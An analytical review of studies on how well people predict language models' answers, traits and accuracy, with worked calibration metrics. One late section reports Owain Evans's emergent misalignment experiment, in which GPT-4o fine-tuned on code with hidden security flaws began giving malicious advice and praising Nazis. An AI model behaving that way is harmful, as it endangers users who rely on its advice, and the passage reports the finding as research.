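- A scalar adjustment makes a word such as "all" weaker or stronger, so "Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?"

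The table shows the volunteers' accuracy. The last column gives the score for answer-repeating, or always predicting that GPT-4 will give the same answer to the follow-up question as to the starter question. This score is calculated from figures in Hong and Roth's appendix for their full set of questions.

| Follow-up question | Without explanation | With explanation | Change (points) | Answer-repeating |
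|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | −2 | 50.3% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | +1 | 47.5% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 0 | 48.3% |
| Flipped presupposition | 36% | 40% | +4 | 46.6% |
| Added context | 76% | 82% | +6 | 65.1% |
| Word substitution | 76% | 80% | +4 | 59.9% |
| Scalar adjustment | 82% | 84% | +2 | 60.3% |
| Overall | 61.4% | 63.4% | +2.0 | 54.0% |

In their results section, Hong and Roth describe the improvements from explanations as "modest and uneven", which is more accurate than their abstract's claim that explanations "consistently improve" accuracy for both people and LLM judges. Human accuracy fell for questions written by GPT-3.5 and did not change for those written by Llama 3.3. The one-point gain for questions written by GPT-4 is doubtful, because the seven scores with explanations average 63.6%, not the reported 63.4%. The averages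 would match only if the GPT-4 score was 46%, which would mean no gain.

The gains are also small compared with the likely margin of error. Hong and Roth mention 50 questions of each type in one place and 100 in another, so the overall gain is either 7 or 14 extra correct predictions. If the two rounds were independent samples, the 95% margin of error would be about 7 points with 50 questions of each type and 5 points with 100. The same volunteers took part in both rounds, which could make the true margin narrower, but a two-point gain is still weak evidence that the explanations helped.

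Explanations may have helped so little with the model-written questions in Hong and Roth's study because the language models saw only the starter question and its answer when writing them. Many of these questions may therefore have concerned things the explanation never mentioned. In Chen and colleagues' study, the models also saw the explanation and wrote questions that it was likely to settle, so explanations had the best chance of being useful.

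### Below-chance accuracy

Without explanations, volunteers scored only 36% on flipped presuppositions, while random guessing would average 50%. Random guesses would score this low about 3% of the time with 50 independent predictions and 0.3% of the time with 100. Luck is therefore an unlikely cause, though still possible with 50 predictions. A more likely cause is that volunteers shared a wrong expectation about how GPT-4 would respond to the changed condition.

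The volunteers' instructions may have encouraged this expectation. They listed some typical ways of reasoning, including "Opposite conditions → opposite answer". For the remade Oscars, this rule suggests that GPT-4 will change its answer from "no" to "yes". Hong and Roth had also designed these follow-up questions so that the correct answer would change.

However, always expecting a change can't fully explain the volunteers' score of 36%. In the full set of questions, the model's answer changed on 53.4% of flipped presuppositions, so always predicting a change would score 53.4% and never predicting one would score 46.6%. Either the volunteers expected changes on the wrong questions, or the 50 questions in the study were unusual. For example, if GPT-4 changed its answer on only 36% of those 50, always predicting a change would score 36%.

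Many of GPT-4's answers to these questions could be predicted. Without seeing an explanation, GPT-4.1, one of Hong and Roth's LLM judges, attempted about two thirds of the flipped presuppositions in the full set and was right on 83% of those. Explanations raised the volunteers' accuracy to only 40%, so they did little to correct whatever expectation was misleading people.

### Answer-repeating

Always predicting that the model will repeat its earlier answer requires no understanding of the model or the question. If the model changes its answer on a share *f* of follow-up questions, this strategy scores 1 − *f*. For scalar adjustments, the appendix lists a change rate of 39.7%, so the strategy scores 60.3%.

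The volunteers did best on the types where answer-repeating works best. Without explanations, they scored between 76% and 82% on added context, word substitutions and scalar adjustments, where answer-repeating scores between 60% and 65%. On the other four types, they scored between 36% and 58%, and answer-repeating scores between 47% and 50%. So the large differences between types may reflect how often GPT-4 changes its answer more than how well people understood the model.

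But the volunteers probably did more than repeat answers. On scalar adjustments, they scored almost 22 points higher than repeating answers would have. The change rates come from the full question set, and the rate in a random sample of 50 could easily differ by 14 points. A difference that large could raise the score for repeating answers to about 74%, still below the volunteers' 82%. Some of the remaining gap could come from volunteers predicting the true answer, because people who know that some birds fly can expect GPT-4 to know it too.

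The instructions make the volunteers' natural habits hard to judge. They also listed "Same conditions → same answer" as a way of reasoning, and one sample justification said that the robot would keep its negative answer. Hong and Roth measured answer-repeating directly only in their LLM judges. Readers could tell how much of the volunteers' accuracy came from repetition if the study reported how often their guesses matched the starter answer and how often GPT-4's answers changed on the same 50 questions.

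### Which question the explanation was about

Hong and Roth told volunteers that the explanation was "the robot's reasoning for the follow-up question", but in the main text they say that they collected explanations of the answers to the starter questions. A screenshot of the study supports the main text. The follow-up question is about Oscars remade to match bowling pins, but the explanation is about ordinary Oscars. It says that Oscars and bowling pins have different shapes and weights, and ends "So the answer is no."

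The difference matters because the prompts required every explanation to end by stating the answer. If the explanations had been about the follow-up questions, volunteers could have copied the answers from them. Volunteers were only 63% accurate, so the explanations were very unlikely to have been about those questions.

The wrong description could still have affected the results. A volunteer who believed it would read "So the answer is no" as GPT-4's answer to the follow-up question, and would predict "no" for the remade Oscars. But the reasons in the explanation support "yes", since the remade Oscars no longer have the wrong shape and weight. The last line always states the answer to the starter question, so anyone who followed it would unintentionally predict that same answer for the follow-up. They might also feel much surer of their predictions, and the volunteers' confidence did rise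 sharply in the second round.

Most volunteers can't have made this mistake on every question. If they had, their accuracy would have moved towards the answer-repeating scores in the table, but on added context, word substitutions and scalar adjustments it rose further above them. A smaller number of mistakes could still have hidden part of a real benefit. Correcting the instructions and removing the final line of each explanation would avoid the problem.

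### The reasoning of newer models

Since 2024, developers have trained reasoning models to write out their working at length before they answer. This text looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers can tell which sentences in a model's reasoning influence later ones.

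Levy and colleagues used two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, and 15 simple maths problems. To test whether one sentence influenced a later one, they deleted the earlier sentence, kept the rest of the text, and had the model write the later sentence again. They removed randomness from the model's output, so any difference had to come from the deletion. A separate language model rated how similar the old and new sentences were in meaning, from 0 to 10. They counted a rating of 2 or lower as a change and 8 or higher as no change.

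Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions about these texts. Every question marked four earlier sentences, and participants had to choose the one whose removal would change a later sentence. As a hint, they saw how the changed sentence would begin.

One problem asks how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The earlier sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model began its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find". A natural but incorrect choice is the earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres.

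Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The best scored 48%. Scientific training, frequent use of AI and time spent on a question made no significant difference. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants agreed on an answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time. Accuracy was 37.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% for Qwen-3, so readers of Qwen-3's text did worse than random guessing.

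The results are strong evidence that people misjudge how one sentence affects the next, but the test's definition of influence is narrow. In the sprint example, the 60-metre figure also appears in the problem, so the model can still find it after the restatement is deleted. Deleting one of two sentences with the same information may change nothing, even if the model uses that information. Deleting a remark such as "let me break this down" can change the order of the steps without changing the answer.

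The test also doesn't measure whether people can predict a model's answers. Both models solved all 15 problems, so anyone who could solve them too could have predicted the models' final answers without reading the reasoning. A person could also misjudge every link between sentences and still learn from the text what the model tends to do.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied a different judgement, namely whether the answer on the screen was correct. They showed high-school graduates DeepSeek-R1's answers to hard science and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Few of the participants could solve the problems themselves. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong. One group of 25 saw only the answers. Four other groups of 25 each saw the answers with one kind of explanation, which was the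 full reasoning, a summary of it, a post-hoc argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that reasoning and post-hoc arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The full reasoning mostly increased acceptance of correct answers. People who saw it accepted 76% of them, compared with 61% for people who saw only the answers. For wrong answers, the reported accuracy implies acceptance rates of about 55% with the reasoning and 53% without it. But each group judged only about 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, so these differences have a margin of error of about 13 points, and the reasoning could still have led people to accept considerably more wrong answers. Arguments for and against the answer gave the best balance, with people accepting about 68% of correct answers and 47% of wrong ones.

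*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) found that people had more difficulty understanding DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning than summaries or post-hoc explanations of it. None of these three studies measured whether reasoning text helps people predict a model's next answer.

Newer tests of that question use language models as predictors. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that explanations helped such predictors for every model tested, and its later version covers 18 models, including Gemini 3. In their second paper, Hong and Roth found that chain-of-thought raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 points, while post-hoc explanations raised it by 3 to 4. But much of the benefit extended to predicting other models. Reasoning from Llama-3-8B improved predictions of that model's answers by 24 points and predictions of other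 models' answers by an average of 18 points. The predictor therefore probably gained mostly information about the passage and the questions, which would help it predict any competent model.

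## What lay people and experts expect of a model

People seldom have an explanation when they decide whether to give a model a task. They rely on what they have heard about the model, how hard the task looks, and the few answers they have seen. In most studies of these expectations, participants predict whether a model will be right, not what it will answer.

### Generalising from one answer

In their 2024 survey, Vafa and colleagues measured how seeing one answer changes what people expect of the next. Participants read a question *x* and estimated the chance that a language model *f* would answer it correctly. They then saw how the model had responded to another question, *x′*, and could revise their estimate. The first estimate is *b(x | f)*. The revised one is *b(x | x′, f)*, which Vafa and colleagues call the human generalization function. The change in belief is

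Δ(*x* | *x′*, *f*) = *b(x | x′, f)* − *b(x | f)*.

Suppose a participant gives a model a 70% chance of correctly answering a question about metabolism, then sees it get a chemistry question wrong and lowers the estimate to 50%. The change in belief is −20 points. If the model had instead answered a question about a sitcom, the participant would probably have left the estimate at 70%.

The questions came from 79 tasks in two collections that developers use to test language models. MMLU supplied 57 subjects, such as law and chemistry, and BIG-Bench Hard supplied 22 tasks designed to be difficult for models. Participants were recruited through the online platform Prolific, and each judged 15 pairs of questions.

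In a pilot survey with randomly chosen pairs, people mostly kept their first estimate. A larger random sample would have contained few examples of beliefs changing, so the researchers ran the main survey in seven stages to find more. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs. Most pairs in the next stage came from the top tenth of BERT's ranking, and the rest from lower down.

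These stages produced 18,480 examples. A final stage added 492 pairs, bringing the total to 18,972. At least eight people judged each of the added pairs, and their majority response counted as one example. The researchers favoured pairs that were likely to change beliefs, so the dataset overstates how often a single answer does.

A participant who leaves an estimate unchanged may see no connection between the questions, or may already expect the model to do well on both. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) gives some support to the second explanation. Its participants expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

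People's changes of belief were partly predictable. Given one of the 492 final pairs that changed beliefs and one that did not, BERT would rank the first higher about 81% of the time. A simple formula based only on whether the model had answered *x′* correctly would do so 60% of the time. BERT gave belief changes an average probability of 0.46 after the model's wrong answers and 0.32 after its right ones. Both figures are probably too high for ordinary questions, because BERT was trained on a dataset with many belief changes, but the difference between them matches a pattern in the survey responses.

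Vafa and colleagues asked about hypothetical models, so participants' estimates leave out whatever people believe about GPT-4 or Claude from reviews, advertising or their own use. Such beliefs can persist even after people use a model. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), 162 people read a description that matched, overstated or understated a model's ability, and then used the model for three tasks. Those who read the overstated description began with a better impression than those who read the understated one. Using the model brought both groups' impressions closer to reality, but the difference between them did not fully disappear. The study measured impressions of the model, not predictions of its answers, so it does not show whether descriptions affect those predictions.

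### How a better model can do worse in use

Vafa and colleagues illustrate the danger of wrong expectations with two imaginary models. Model A answers every arithmetic question correctly and fails at everything else. Model B answers every arithmetic and multivariable calculus question correctly but fails at single-variable calculus. Model B is better because it can answer everything Model A can and more.

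Suppose a user has 100 questions of each of the three kinds. After trying Model A, the user correctly concludes that it can only do arithmetic, gives it the 100 arithmetic questions, and gets 100 right answers. After seeing Model B solve multivariable calculus, the user assumes that it can do all mathematics, gives it all 300 questions, and gets 200 right answers. Model B is the better model, but its accuracy in use is 67%, compared with 100% for Model A.

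Model B still produces twice as many right answers. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the two models are equally useful, with a net value of 100 each. Model B is worse only if wrong answers do more harm than that, as they often would in medicine.

Vafa and colleagues also prove that such a reversal is possible for any two models where one is better in this sense, as long as the better one makes some mistakes and the weaker one gets something right. The proof uses a hypothetical user who asks the better model only a question it gets wrong and the weaker model only a question it gets right. It doesn't show how often real users choose so badly.

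To estimate that, the researchers tested eight models on 500 sampled pairs of questions. They used BERT, rather than a survey about these models, to estimate how strongly people would believe, after seeing a model's answer to the first question, that it would answer the second correctly. If this estimated belief is *b*, each pair adds *b* to the model's total when its second answer is right and *α*(1 − *b*) when it is wrong. The final score is this total divided by the highest possible total.

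The number *α* sets how heavily errors count. Someone who weighs errors this way should use a model only if they think its chance of being right is at least *α*/(1 + *α*). That threshold is 50% when *α* = 1 and 99% when *α* = 99. The table gives the scores of four of the models.

| Threshold | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
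| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50% and 90% thresholds and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues attribute this to false confidence. A more capable model answers the first question correctly more often, which raises people's expectations for the second, even when the model will get it wrong. In one case from the survey, people who saw a model correctly track players' positions in a football team became more confident that it would solve another puzzle of the same kind. Llama-2 (70B) solved the first puzzle but failed the second.

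The reversal is small. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the answers that turn out wrong. Judging by the scores, people would have given those answers a little over a 60% chance of being right, whichever model produced them. GPT-4 and Alpaca differ by 0.013, which could be chance, though scores also fell as the Llama-2 models got larger, from 0.388 to 0.386 to 0.381. Under another scoring rule, GPT-4 was still the best model at 95% and became the worst only at 99%. Someone who requires 99% certainty would not use a model they believe has a 60% chance of being right, so the score penalises expectations that might never lead to a mistake.

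### Judging a model by what people find hard

One participant in Vafa and colleagues' survey explained a change of belief by saying that the model "had a problem with an easy question". The participant seems to have assumed that questions that are easy for people should also be easy for a model.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested this assumption with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 (August 2023 version) solved 82% of the problems, and the adults solved 67%. ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, from those that nearly all adults could solve to those that hardly any could.

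The researchers then asked 911 people to solve ten of the problems each and to estimate the chance that ChatGPT had answered each one correctly, with a small payment for accurate estimates. Another 222 people made the same estimates about a randomly chosen person. The first group gave ChatGPT an average chance of 80%, which was almost exactly right, but misjudged how its accuracy varied with difficulty. They expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest, overestimating it on easy problems and underestimating it on hard ones.

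Each 10-point rise in human difficulty lowered the estimates for ChatGPT by about 3 points and those for a person by nearly 7. The effect may be smaller for ChatGPT because participants thought it was better at mathematics, and anyone who expects a strong performance will expect fewer failures on hard problems. The difference therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they thought difficulty mattered less for ChatGPT. Dreyfuss and Raux checked this by looking at the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people. Their estimates for a person fell by 3.5 points for each 10-point rise in difficulty, much like the estimates for ChatGPT.

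Dreyfuss and Raux call this habit human projection and describe it with a simple formula:

perceived difficulty = *λ* × human difficulty + (1 − *λ*) × model difficulty.

When *λ* = 0, people judge a task by how hard it is for the model, and when *λ* = 1, they judge it by how hard it is for people. If 80% of people fail a problem but the model fails it only 20% of the time, someone with *λ* = 0.5 will treat its difficulty as 50.

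Projection also affects what people learn from a single answer. Someone who fails an easy problem is probably weak at mathematics, and someone who solves a very hard one is probably strong. If people reason the same way about a model, failure on an easy problem should lower their expectations more than failure on a hard one, and success on a hard problem should raise them more than success on an easy one. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this by asking participants what they expected of ChatGPT on a hard problem, before and after showing them its answer to another problem. They estimated that success on a very hard problem raised expectations about 13 points more than success on a very easy one, and that failure on an easy problem lowered expectations about 5 points more than failure on a hard one. ChatGPT's accuracy did not depend on how hard the problems were for people, so its behaviour did not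 justify these differences.

More experience only partly corrected the habit. In another experiment, 117 participants each made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a person or an AI, and saw after each one whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to use people for easy problems and the AI for hard ones. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 55% of participants ended with that policy and 34% chose the AI for everything. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", 73% ended with the best policy and 15% chose the AI for everything. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

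A field experiment tested a related kind of projection by showing about 900 parents and expectant parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. All the mistaken answers were equally useless, but some were further from anything a person would say. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to fit the seat is a more understandable mistake than advice on baby food. The stranger mistakes lowered people's expectations of the chatbot much more, although most of its answers were highly useful. Of the participants who saw the stranger mistakes, 39% asked for a link to Dewey, compared with 49% of the others.

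Judging models by human difficulty is a mistake on only some tasks. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., 2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on additions, anagrams, geography, science questions and tasks such as reformatting text. Participants, mostly non-experts, estimated how likely people were to fail at these tasks. The researchers used those estimates to place each item on a difficulty scale from 0 to 100. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scored about 35, and unscrambling "ngiotuq" scored about 50.

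In Zhou and colleagues' study, the models almost always did worse on items that were harder for people. Someone who expected more failures on harder items would therefore have been broadly right, so projecting human difficulty onto a model looks more like a reasonable rule that failed on Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematics problems than like a bias. The two studies differ in their models, tasks and measures of difficulty, and Zhou and colleagues' items covered a very wide range, from single-digit sums to sums of 100-digit numbers. Averaging over many items doesn't alone explain the different results, because Dreyfuss and Raux also grouped their problems into ten levels of difficulty and found no trend.

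But the models also got easy items wrong. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even on the easiest items, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on items of medium or high difficulty. The one clear exception was GPT-4 on easier science questions, where it was nearly perfect. Zhou and colleagues argue that users therefore have no range of easy tasks in which they can safely stop checking. When other participants checked the models' answers, the only items on which they rarely accepted wrong ones were easy additions and many anagrams, whose solutions are simple to verify.

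Those models date from 2020 to 2023, and none of them reason at length before answering. In a companion document, Zhou and colleagues give dozens of examples of similar failures in later models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, an early reasoning model. The examples were hand-picked, so they show that such failures still occurred but not how often.

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) gives better evidence because it first removed faulty and ambiguous questions from a set of simple tests. Almost every leading model of the time still made mistakes on almost every test. Removing those questions also showed that raw error counts can be misleading. On one test, the average number of errors per model fell from 56.2 to 9.9, so most of the apparent failures were due to faults in the questions or the answer key. On another, it fell only from 16.6 to 15.0.

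Newer models' failures on hard items have become less predictable. *The Shared Word* (2026) grouped Dutch word puzzles by how many of three human judgements were correct. Most models did better on the puzzles that people found easier. Aya Expanse 32B solved 18% of the puzzles that all three judgements got wrong and 47% of those that all three got right. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three got wrong, so anyone who expected it to fail where people fail would usually have been mistaken. The researchers inspected these puzzles without finding a single reason for its success.

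A small test by Vafa and colleagues suggests that people generalise more accurately about other people than about models. Participants saw answers to chemistry and logic questions without knowing whether a person or a language model had written them. Their predictions about the next answer were more often correct when a person had written it, both when they were confident it would be right and when they expected it to be wrong. Because participants did not know which they were judging, the difference probably comes mainly from how people and models make mistakes. However, the human answers came from only 15 people, and the test covered only two kinds of question.

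### Predicting a chatbot's traits

In a 2025 study by Karny and colleagues, participants misjudged eleven of fifteen traits in chatbots they had designed. Their predictions still correlated with the measured values for all fifteen traits, so they had some idea of what their instructions would do. For empathy, the correlation was 0.68. Participants could tell fairly well which instructions would produce a more empathetic chatbot, and went wrong mainly in predicting how empathetic it would be on the study's scale.

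That scale was based on the activations of a model with only about 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The researchers built it in several steps:

1. They had the model respond to various situations under opposite instructions, such as to show compassion or to be detached, and kept the responses that another language model judged to fit the instructions.
2. They averaged the model's activations over each set of responses and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction in the model's activity that corresponds to empathy.
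3. They ran a participant's system prompt through the model and measured how far the activations at its last token (the last piece of text) pointed in that direction.
4. They divided this value by the most extreme value they had obtained from prompts written to express the trait, or its opposite, as strongly as possible.

The score therefore existed before the chatbot had replied to anyone. It estimates how strongly a prompt pushes the model towards a trait. The researchers checked the scores on prompts written to express each trait at one of five levels, and found that the scores followed the levels the prompts asked for. Nobody compared the scores with how the participants' chatbots then behaved.

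The last step may also have made people look too optimistic. If a participant rates their chatbot's empathy at 9 out of 10, which is 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1, the prediction counts as accurate only if the prompt scores about 80% as high as the most extreme test prompt. Karny and colleagues noticed that shorter prompts scored higher than longer ones with the same meaning, and some of their extreme prompts were a single sentence long. An ordinary prompt of several sentences could therefore score well below 0.8 and still produce a very empathetic chatbot. The researchers suggest that converting the ratings may have made people's predictions look more extreme than they were.

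The eleven errors are not independent either, because the traits come in opposite pairs, such as funny and serious. A participant who expected a funnier chatbot than the score indicated could be wrong about both traits. Three pairs contributed two errors each: funny and serious, casual and formal, and honest and sycophantic. The largest error in the study was an underestimate of seriousness. Exaggerated ratings alone can't easily explain it, because the scores for seriousness were higher than people had predicted, not just less extreme.

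The study supports the claim that people's predictions rose and fell with the model's internal scores but were often higher or lower than those scores, which is narrower than its headline result. It does not establish that the chatbots surprised their designers. After ten minutes of chatting, participants gave an average rating of about 6 out of 7 when asked whether they had created the character they wanted. People can be satisfied with a chatbot and still miss its faults, so a firmer test would have independent raters score the conversations and compare those scores with the predictions.

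### Lay people and experts

An expert on AI models might use chatbots every day, know how developers build and train them, or have studied one model closely. Each kind of experience should help with different predictions.

Daily users see many answers, but only to the questions they ask, and they learn about a model's errors only when they notice them. Technical training can reveal weaknesses that people miss when they judge a task by how hard it is for humans. Dreyfuss and Raux mention that ChatGPT passed a business-school course but miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". The miscount is less baffling to someone who knows that language models process text in chunks of several letters. But even people with technical training need experience of a particular model to know whether it gets a particular sum wrong.

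The evidence is clearest, though old, for the value of experience with a particular model. In a 2018 study by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, people who had practised with feedback on one model predicted its exact answers more than twice as often as newcomers did, and they needed no technical training to do so.

In Levy and colleagues' 2025 test with reasoning texts, neither frequent use of AI nor scientific training significantly affected accuracy. But participants as a whole did little better than guessing, so any effect of experience would have been hard to detect. The result also concerns the inner workings of reasoning text and may not hold for predictions of a model's answers.

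Other studies can't separate the three kinds of experience. Hong and Roth recruited too few people with technical knowledge for a comparison. Dreyfuss and Raux recorded how familiar participants were with AI, but used this only to adjust their estimates. Vafa and colleagues and Karny and colleagues recruited from the general public, and neither team gave AI researchers the same task. These studies therefore don't show whether experts predict models better than lay people.

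There is some evidence on what experts expect when they predict the effects of training rather than a single answer. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, the alignment researcher Owain Evans describes an experiment with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. His team trained it further on examples in which an assistant gives users code with hidden security flaws. The model then began to misbehave in ways unrelated to code, such as giving malicious advice and praising Nazis. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

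Before revealing the result, the team ran what Evans calls "a little survey" to see if people could predict it, and the respondents did not expect it. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a post on follow-up research, adds that the respondents were experts and that their responses showed the result to be "highly unexpected". Evans also knows of no theory that had predicted it.

A survey about one experiment can't show how well experts predict in general. Researchers are more likely to mention such a survey when the answers were wrong, because that makes the experiment's result more striking. A fair measure would need predictions for many experiments, collected beforehand and reported whatever the outcome. Without lay respondents, the survey also can't show whether expertise helped. Experts may have been less surprised than lay people would have been, or more surprised if their training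 gave them firmer reasons to expect a narrow effect.

Such a prediction would have to be precise, because the misbehaviour depended on the details of the experiment. It disappeared when the team trained on the same examples without the security flaws, and mostly disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code. Weaker models showed much less of it. Even the affected models misbehaved in only some of their answers, and how often they did so varied when the team repeated the training. Someone who predicted "some bad behaviour outside coding" and someone who predicted "no general change in the model's character" could both have claimed to be partly right, unless the question specified the model, the training data and how often the misbehaviour had to occur.

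## Confidence and how well it tracks accuracy

Knowing how far to trust a prediction is a separate skill from making one. Someone who is often wrong about a model but knows which guesses are least reliable can check those and act on the rest, which someone equally sure of every guess can't do. Many prediction tests therefore ask participants how confident they are.

Researchers assess confidence ratings for calibration and discrimination, and a person can do well on one and badly on the other. Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches the share of their predictions that are correct, so a well-calibrated person is right on about 80% of the predictions they make with 80% confidence. Discrimination is how much higher their confidence is on correct predictions than on incorrect ones.

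### Measuring calibration and discrimination

Suppose a participant makes ten yes/no predictions about a model, five with 90% confidence and five with 60%, and gets three right in each group. Accuracy is 0.60 and mean confidence is (0.90 + 0.60)/2 = 0.75. The simplest measure of calibration is

overconfidence = mean confidence − accuracy = 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15.

When overconfidence is measured as mean confidence minus accuracy, opposite errors cancel out. For example, a participant might get three of five predictions right at 90% confidence and four of five right at 50% confidence. Their mean confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so their measured overconfidence is zero, even though their confidence was 30 percentage points too high in the first group and 30 points too low in the second.

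Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids this by measuring the gap within each group before averaging. Sort *N* predictions into groups of similar confidence, and let group *k* have *nₖ* predictions, mean confidence *cₖ* and accuracy *aₖ*. Then

ECE = Σ (*nₖ*/*N*) × |*cₖ* − *aₖ*|.

For the ten predictions, this is 0.5 × |0.90 − 0.60| + 0.5 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.15.

Expected calibration error (ECE) needs a lot of data, because chance alone produces some error in small samples. If someone's 60% predictions come true 60% of the time in the long run, a set of ten will still have an ECE of about 0.12 on average, because it usually won't include exactly six correct ones. Researchers can pool predictions from many participants, but then one person's overconfidence may cancel another's underconfidence.

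The Brier score combines calibration, discrimination and accuracy in one number. Let *cᵢ* be the confidence in prediction *i*, and let *yᵢ* be 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*cᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²,

and lower scores are better. A right prediction at 90% adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, the amounts are 0.16 and 0.36. The ten predictions add up to 2.85, so the score is 0.285. Stating 50% every time always scores 0.25, so this participant's confidence ratings were worse than none.

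To see where a score comes from, statisticians split it into three parts. With *a* for overall accuracy,

Brier score = Σ (*nₖ*/*N*)(*cₖ* − *aₖ*)² − Σ (*nₖ*/*N*)(*aₖ* − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*).

These parts are miscalibration, resolution and uncertainty. Resolution is how much accuracy differs between the confidence groups, and it lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy. The split is exact when all predictions in a group have the same stated confidence. In the example, miscalibration is 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.045, resolution is zero because both groups are 60% accurate, and uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The total is again 0.285.

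A common measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of right predictions above a confidence threshold against the share of wrong ones above it, for every possible threshold. If every right prediction is paired with every wrong one, AUC equals the share of pairs in which the right prediction has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect discrimination and 0.5 means none. The example has 6 × 4 = 24 pairs. The right prediction has higher confidence in 6, lower in 6 and the same in 12, so AUC is (6 + 12/2)/24 = 0.5.

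The table compares this participant with three others who also get six of ten predictions right.

| Stated confidence | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (3 of 5 right) and 60% (3 of 5 right) | +0.15 | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.50 |
| 90% (4 of 5 right) and 60% (2 of 5 right) | +0.15 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| Always 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| Always 50% | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.250 | 0.50 |

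The participant in the second row is as overconfident as the one in the first but has the best Brier score, because their higher ratings mostly go with right predictions. The participant who always says 60% is perfectly calibrated, but their ratings don't help anyone decide which predictions to check. A study that reports only calibration can therefore miss whether higher ratings go with right predictions, which matters most to someone using the predictions.

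### Why honest probabilities score best

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that people get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. Suppose a participant thinks a prediction has a probability *p* of being right, but states *c*. The expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*c* − *p*)².

The participant controls only (*c* − *p*)², which is smallest when *c* = *p*. Someone who is 60% sure and says 90% adds 0.09 to their expected penalty.

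Many natural-looking scoring rules don't reward participants for reporting their true confidence. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A participant who is 60% sure would then expect to lose 0.48 by saying 60% but only 0.40 by saying 100%. The rule would encourage exaggeration, which the researcher might mistake for overconfidence. Even a proper rule, under which truthful reports give the best expected score, fails if only the top scorer wins a prize, because extreme probabilities then offer a better chance of coming first.

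Log loss, another proper rule, gives a prediction made with confidence *c* a penalty of −ln *c* if it is right and −ln(1 − *c*) if it is wrong. At 50% confidence, the penalty is 0.69 either way. The two rules differ most when someone is nearly certain and wrong. A wrong prediction at 99.9% confidence has a penalty of 6.9 under log loss, which has no upper limit, while the Brier penalty cannot exceed 1.

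### A public quiz about GPT-4

*A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023), an online quiz about GPT-4 as OpenAI first released it, uses log loss to score players' predictions. Players see a question, such as what the capital of France is, and its correct answer, then enter the probability that GPT-4 will get it right.

The quiz's results pages list other players' average loss on each of 28 questions. On one of Carlini's pages, the averages range from 0.117 for the capital of France to 2.398 for a question labelled "ASCII hello", with a mean of about 1.40. On 26 of the 28 questions, players did worse on average than the 0.69 they would have got by leaving the default of 50% in place.

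These averages do not show that most players did worse than the default. If eight players in nine stayed at 50% and the ninth was 99.9% sure of the wrong outcome, the average would also be about 1.4. One of Carlini's players was 99.9% sure 13 times and wrong three of those times. Those three mistakes account for 60% of the player's total loss. On the other 25 questions, the player's average loss was 0.55, which is better than the default.

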